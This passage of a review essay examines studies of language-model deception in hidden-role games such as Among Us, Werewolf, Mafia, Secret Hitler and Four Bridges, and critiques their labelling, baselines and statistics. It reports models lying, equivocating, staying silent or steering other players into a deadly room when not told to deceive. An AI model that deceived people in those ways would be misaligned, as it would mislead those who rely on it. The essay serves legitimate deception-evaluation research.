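| Running away after a kill | Action | 352 | +0.414 |
| Leaving a body unreported | Action | 187 | +0.270 |
| Turning a target's own words against it | Words | 286 | +0.210 |
| Answering an accusation with another | Words | 1,610 | +0.164 |
| Inventing an alibi | Words | 692 | −0.017 |
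| Pretending to do a task | Action | 2,194 | −0.070 |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that actions contributed more to winning than words did. The correlations support this, but the three acts most correlated with winning all require a kill. Impostors win once they equal the crewmates in number, which means eliminating four of the six, so they are bound to win more often in games with more kills. The share of kills that nobody saw would measure stealth better than the number of unseen kills.

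The way these games ended is stronger evidence that talk mattered little. Crewmates won 105 of the 192 games, 98 by finishing their tasks and only 7 by voting out both impostors. An impostor could still win often without saying anything useful in meetings. A high impostor win rate in MineAmongUs is therefore mostly evidence of skill at movement and timing. A team that wants to measure persuasion should choose a game decided by votes.

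In a second experiment, 12 models played 1,152 games, with every model facing every other on both sides. The judge model labelled the games of the three best and three worst impostors. The best three pretended to do tasks 12.6 times per game and the worst three 1.9 times, while both groups answered accusations with counter-accusations about equally often (7.2 and 7.6 times). Pretending to work correlated with winning across these six models (0.72), but hardly at all across the 192 earlier games. The correlation of 0.72 is not statistically significant, because with six models it would have to exceed 0.81, and choosing the extremes makes it look stronger than it would among all 12.

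There was also no single successful style. False statements made up a similar share of deceptive acts for Kimi K2.5 (43.2%) and Qwen3.5-9B (43.5%), but Kimi K2.5 won 66.7% of its impostor games and Qwen3.5-9B won only 36.5%. How often a model lies evidently has little to do with how well it lies.

Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they count as deception may just be good play, since an impostor that moves efficiently will look deceptive and win. They describe their results as "game-bounded behavioral deception".

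### Two studies that disagree about lying

Milkowski and Weninger studied the language of impostors in a text version of Among Us. They ran 100 games for each of 11 combinations of player and impostor numbers, with four to eight players per game. Llama 3.2 controlled every player. Gemini then sorted the statements made in meetings into falsification (stating something false), concealment (leaving something out) and equivocation (being vague enough to mislead without lying).

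Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements and falsification 2.2%. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages outright lies but not vagueness. The mix of deception hardly differed between games the impostors won and games they lost (p = 0.22), and the number of statements of each type didn't predict who won. Equivocation rose with the number of players voted out, which they attribute to social pressure. But a game with more votes has more meetings, so it would contain more statements of every kind even without social pressure.

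MineAmongUs uses the same three categories for its verbal acts, which come from a 1996 theory of deception between people. Adding up its published counts gives nearly the opposite result:

| | Milkowski and Weninger | Ahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models playing | Llama 3.2 | GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3.6-27B |
| Model labelling | Gemini | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Falsification | 2.2% | 91.8% |
| Equivocation | 91.2% | 1.4% |
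| Concealment | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Unclassified | 6.0% | – |

The labels probably explain much of the gap, though the players may also have behaved differently. Ahn and colleagues count every counter-accusation as falsification and hedged speech as concealment. Milkowski and Weninger have no label for honest statements, so vague but innocent remarks may have been labelled equivocation.

Their check on the labels can't rule this out. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of 50 statements, more than the two humans agreed with each other (73%). But if 91% of statements are equivocation, a labeller that always answered "equivocation" would do about as well. A random sample of 50 would contain about one outright lie, too few to show whether Gemini recognises lies. The sample should have included equal numbers from each category.

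### Scoring single statements

A win rate gives one result per game, while scoring each statement gives dozens and can show what kind of deception a model uses. But it is hard to decide which statements are deceptive. The easiest method is to treat everything a werewolf says as a lie, but werewolves say many true things. *Tells of a Lying Machine* notes that the role labels in its own data don't establish whether any particular statement is true.

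In *WOLF*, the speaker privately records after each statement whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it was an omission, a distortion, a misdirection or a fabrication. Every other player records whether the statement seemed deceptive and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Researchers can then measure deception from the speakers' labels and detection from how well the listeners' labels match them.

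The paper's published figures are inconsistent. The abstract describes 7,320 statements and reports that werewolves deceived in 31% of turns. The results section covers 324 statements, 69.4% of which the speakers labelled deceptive. At the reported average of 32.4 statements per game, 324 statements would come from ten games, not the 100 that the paper describes. Another table covers 710 statements, 60% of them honest.

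Even if one set of figures is right, the labels don't separate liars from honest players. In the table by role, werewolves called 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76%) and ordinary villagers 107 of 150 (71%), a gap that could easily be due to chance. Villagers apparently counted caution and leaving things out as deception. When listeners called a statement deceptive, they were right 72% of the time, but random guessing would have done as well because about 72% of the statements they rated carried that label.

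Self-labels also make models hard to compare. A model that judges itself leniently will look more honest than a strict one that says the same things. A player may also speak differently after classifying its own statement, as the paper acknowledges.

An outside judge model applies one standard to everyone, but the scores depend on that standard, as the two Among Us studies illustrate. A judge may also favour text from its own model family. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) reduced both problems in a game where one of four players knows which room is deadly. Three non-competing judge models labelled only what each message said, such as whether it called a room dangerous. They weren't told the speaker's role, which room was deadly or how the game ended. Fixed rules then combined their labels with the game log to assign each game a category. The category was the same whichever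 judge's labels were used in 346 of 392 games (88%), and human annotators agreed with the final category 85% of the time in a sample of 24 games.

Other tournaments could divide the work this way. A program can check a claim such as "I was in Electrical" against the log, so the judge only has to work out what a message claims. That is easier than deciding whether the speaker meant to mislead.

### Comparing models with people

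None of these measures shows whether a model deceives well by human standards. *Hidden in Plain Text* compares 35 Mafia games between GPT-4o players with 28 games between people recruited online. GPT-4 Turbo read the transcripts, with the roles removed, and guessed which two players were mafia. The study assumes that the less often it guesses correctly, the better the mafia's deception.

| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games: at least one mafioso found | Human games: at least one found |
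|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| Average | 52% | 59% |
| Random guess | 38% | 40% |

The paper concludes that GPT-4o deceives better than people do. The average gap is about 6 points, with a margin of error of 14 points if every row is treated as independent. The rows reuse the same games, so the true margin is larger. On the fourth day, people do better than GPT-4o, though that day has data from only 17 games.

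The transcripts also differ in ways unrelated to deceit. A GPT-4o game runs to about 29,500 words and a human game to about 430. The paper argues that length didn't overwhelm the detector because its accuracy rose as it read more days. But later days also add useful evidence from votes and deaths, so accuracy could rise even if the length hurt the detector. When GPT-4o plays every role, the innocent players write like the mafia. A detector may then fail because all the players sound alike, regardless of how well the mafia lies.

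Bauer compared models with people and simple programs in Secret Hitler. In the five-player version, three liberals face a fascist and Hitler, who know each other's roles. Each round the president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If elected, they secretly choose which policy to pass from a few random cards, so a fascist can blame a fascist policy on the draw. The fascist side wins by passing six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three have passed.

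Each tested model played at least 100 games against four reputation-based bots. The human figures come from about 1,000 games between experienced players on a website.

| Player | Win rate as liberal | As fascist | As Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 41% | 24% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 33% | 85% |
| R1 Distill 70B | 50% | 59% | 97% |
| Expert humans | 45% | 58% | 55% |

Bauer attributes R1 Distill's 97% to agreeableness rather than extraordinary deception. Hitler's best strategy is to behave like the most agreeable liberal at the table, and chatbots are trained to be agreeable. Gemma 3 12B approved 95% of proposed governments, while the human players approved 53%.

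The opponents' design makes persuasion an even less likely explanation. Each bot keeps a reputation score for every other player and updates it based on that player's actions, such as the policies they passed. A language model writes the bots' chat, but Bauer describes no way for chat to affect their votes. If there is none, R1 Distill could not have won votes by talking.

Bauer measured concealment separately by having Llama 3.3 70B follow each game and guess the tested model's role. The reasoning models did worse than the others on this measure, partly because of the leaked reasoning. An answer of "unknown" counts as successful deception, which rewards a model for giving Llama little evidence of its role.

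Bauer also had models replay decisions from near the end of human games. Where the proposed governments matched by party, a different rule-based player, which follows a strategy guide, agreed with the expert's vote 86.7% of the time, compared with 59.7% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53.8% for a random player. This suggests poor judgement by Llama, although the comparison may overstate the rule-based player's skill. Rule-based liberals always vote yes, and most of the experts' votes were probably yes too, because Secret Hitler usually ends with an elected government.

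The human games lasted 12.9 rounds on average and the models' games about 8. Bauer attributes this difference to the models' readiness to agree. But most of the human games had seven players, and in a seven-player game Hitler doesn't know who the fascists are, which may explain some of the difference in length and in win rates.

Each kind of baseline can answer a different question:

| Baseline | What it can show | What would spoil it |
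|---|---|---|
| Random play or guessing | Whether a score is better than luck | A different number of players or options |
| Bots that ignore chat | How often a model wins through actions alone | Treating those wins as persuasion |
| Recorded human games | Whether models play and talk like people | Different rules, group sizes or transcript lengths |
| People and models in the same game | Whether models can deceive people | Players who can tell which seats are models |

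Only the last would show that a model is dangerous to people, and neither study included it.

### What a high score means for safety

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, cites *Hoodwinked* and Among Us as evidence that AI can already deceive well enough to succeed in such games. Few researchers would dispute this, but they disagree about what it implies, because a game that assigns a model the deceiver's role tests how well it can deceive, not how likely it is to do so when it isn't given that role.

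Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, go further and question whether such behaviour is the kind of deception that matters for safety. They are mainly concerned with deception in which an agent acts because of the effect it expects to have on someone's beliefs. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may only have learned that whining works, without expecting to change what its owner believes. One test is whether the dog gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical.

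The same method works on a model playing a werewolf. A team could tell the model that the Seer has already proved its guilt to everyone, and see whether it still repeats the same alibi. Adapting a story to what the other players believe is more worrying than reciting typical werewolf lines.

Smith and colleagues also doubt that role-play counts as deception, since an actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to fool anyone. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a test prompt in which a guard has reason to lie to the president, it wrote stage directions about its own posture and steady voice, as if composing fiction. The comparison with acting is imperfect for hidden-role games, because the other players do end up with false beliefs, but the model may be treating them all as characters in the same story. Smith and colleagues consider the question open, and they count Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's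 Among Us study among the most sophisticated examples of model deception they know of.

*Four Bridges* tries to measure models' propensity to deceive by not instructing them to do so. Four players choose among four rooms, three with food and one deadly. A player alone in a food room scores 2, two sharing a room score 1 each, and larger groups score nothing. A player who enters the deadly room loses a point. One player learns which room is deadly and can warn the others, but if one of them dies, there is less competition for food. Eight models each played the informed player in 49 games.

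The informed model behaved deceptively in 73% of games, with rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. These rates use a broad definition of deception that includes staying silent. Grok stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent someone else to the deadly room in 69% of its games, and without that category its rate would be 31%. Claude Opus 5 actively proposed the deadly room to another player in 90% of its games. Outright false statements occurred in only one of the 392 games.

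Counting wins would have revealed almost none of this. The informed player got a food room to itself in 91% of games, and this rate differed little between honest and deceptive behaviour. Even when it named the deadly room, someone walked in 81% of the time, because the others often doubted the warning.

When all the players were told that one of them knew which room was deadly, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to zero in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% in Claude Opus 5. But the number of games with outright false statements rose from 1 to 42, and Grok accounted for 28 of those games. Nearly all the false statements were denials of having the secret. Telling the informed player that the room was permanently fatal had a substantial effect only on Claude Opus 5, whose deception rate fell to 76%. The other models may not care about the deaths of fellow agents,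 or may not believe that anyone dies in a game. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Casey and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt tells players to maximise their score and calls the informed player's knowledge secret, which comes fairly close to suggesting silence. They argue that models which suspect a test would hide less, so the true rates of hiding may be higher than those measured. They also say that a model which sees the situation as a game may care less about consequences, which would make the true rates lower.

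In *LieCraft*, players choose whether to be the saboteur. Olson and colleagues separately score how often a model chooses sabotage, how well it deceives when it does, and how accurately it accuses others. All 12 models showed some willingness to act unethically, hide their intentions and lie outright. Choosing a role that the game offers is weaker evidence of a propensity to deceive than misleading others in *Four Bridges*, which has no such role. But the separate scores distinguish a model's willingness to deceive from its skill at it.

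There is still a good case for running games with assigned roles. Mittal argues that nobody can measure or reduce deceptive behaviour without first eliciting it, and a game does this without real victims. Games can also reveal a capability before anyone sees it used in the real world. Mittal warns, for example, that the process DeepSeek-V3.1 used to write itself notes between games could also produce deceptive prompts for use outside them. A low score doesn't show that a model lacks the ability to deceive, since a poor harness or an agreeable manner can hide it.

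Some evidence also suggests that deception in games and deception elsewhere share something inside a model. Casey and colleagues shifted Qwen3.6-27B's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, which other researchers had derived from situations outside *Four Bridges*. At full strength, this cut the model's deception in the game from 86% to zero. The same method had already reduced lying by Among Us impostors and improved results on a standard honesty benchmark. One adjustment would be unlikely to reduce both kinds of deception if lying as a werewolf were unrelated to ordinary dishonesty. However, the adjustment might just make the model more forthcoming about everything, including a role it has agreed to play.

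A team could test the connection directly by entering the same models in a Werewolf tournament and in *Four Bridges*, then checking whether the models that play werewolf best are also the most likely to mislead without being told to. With only eight models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance.
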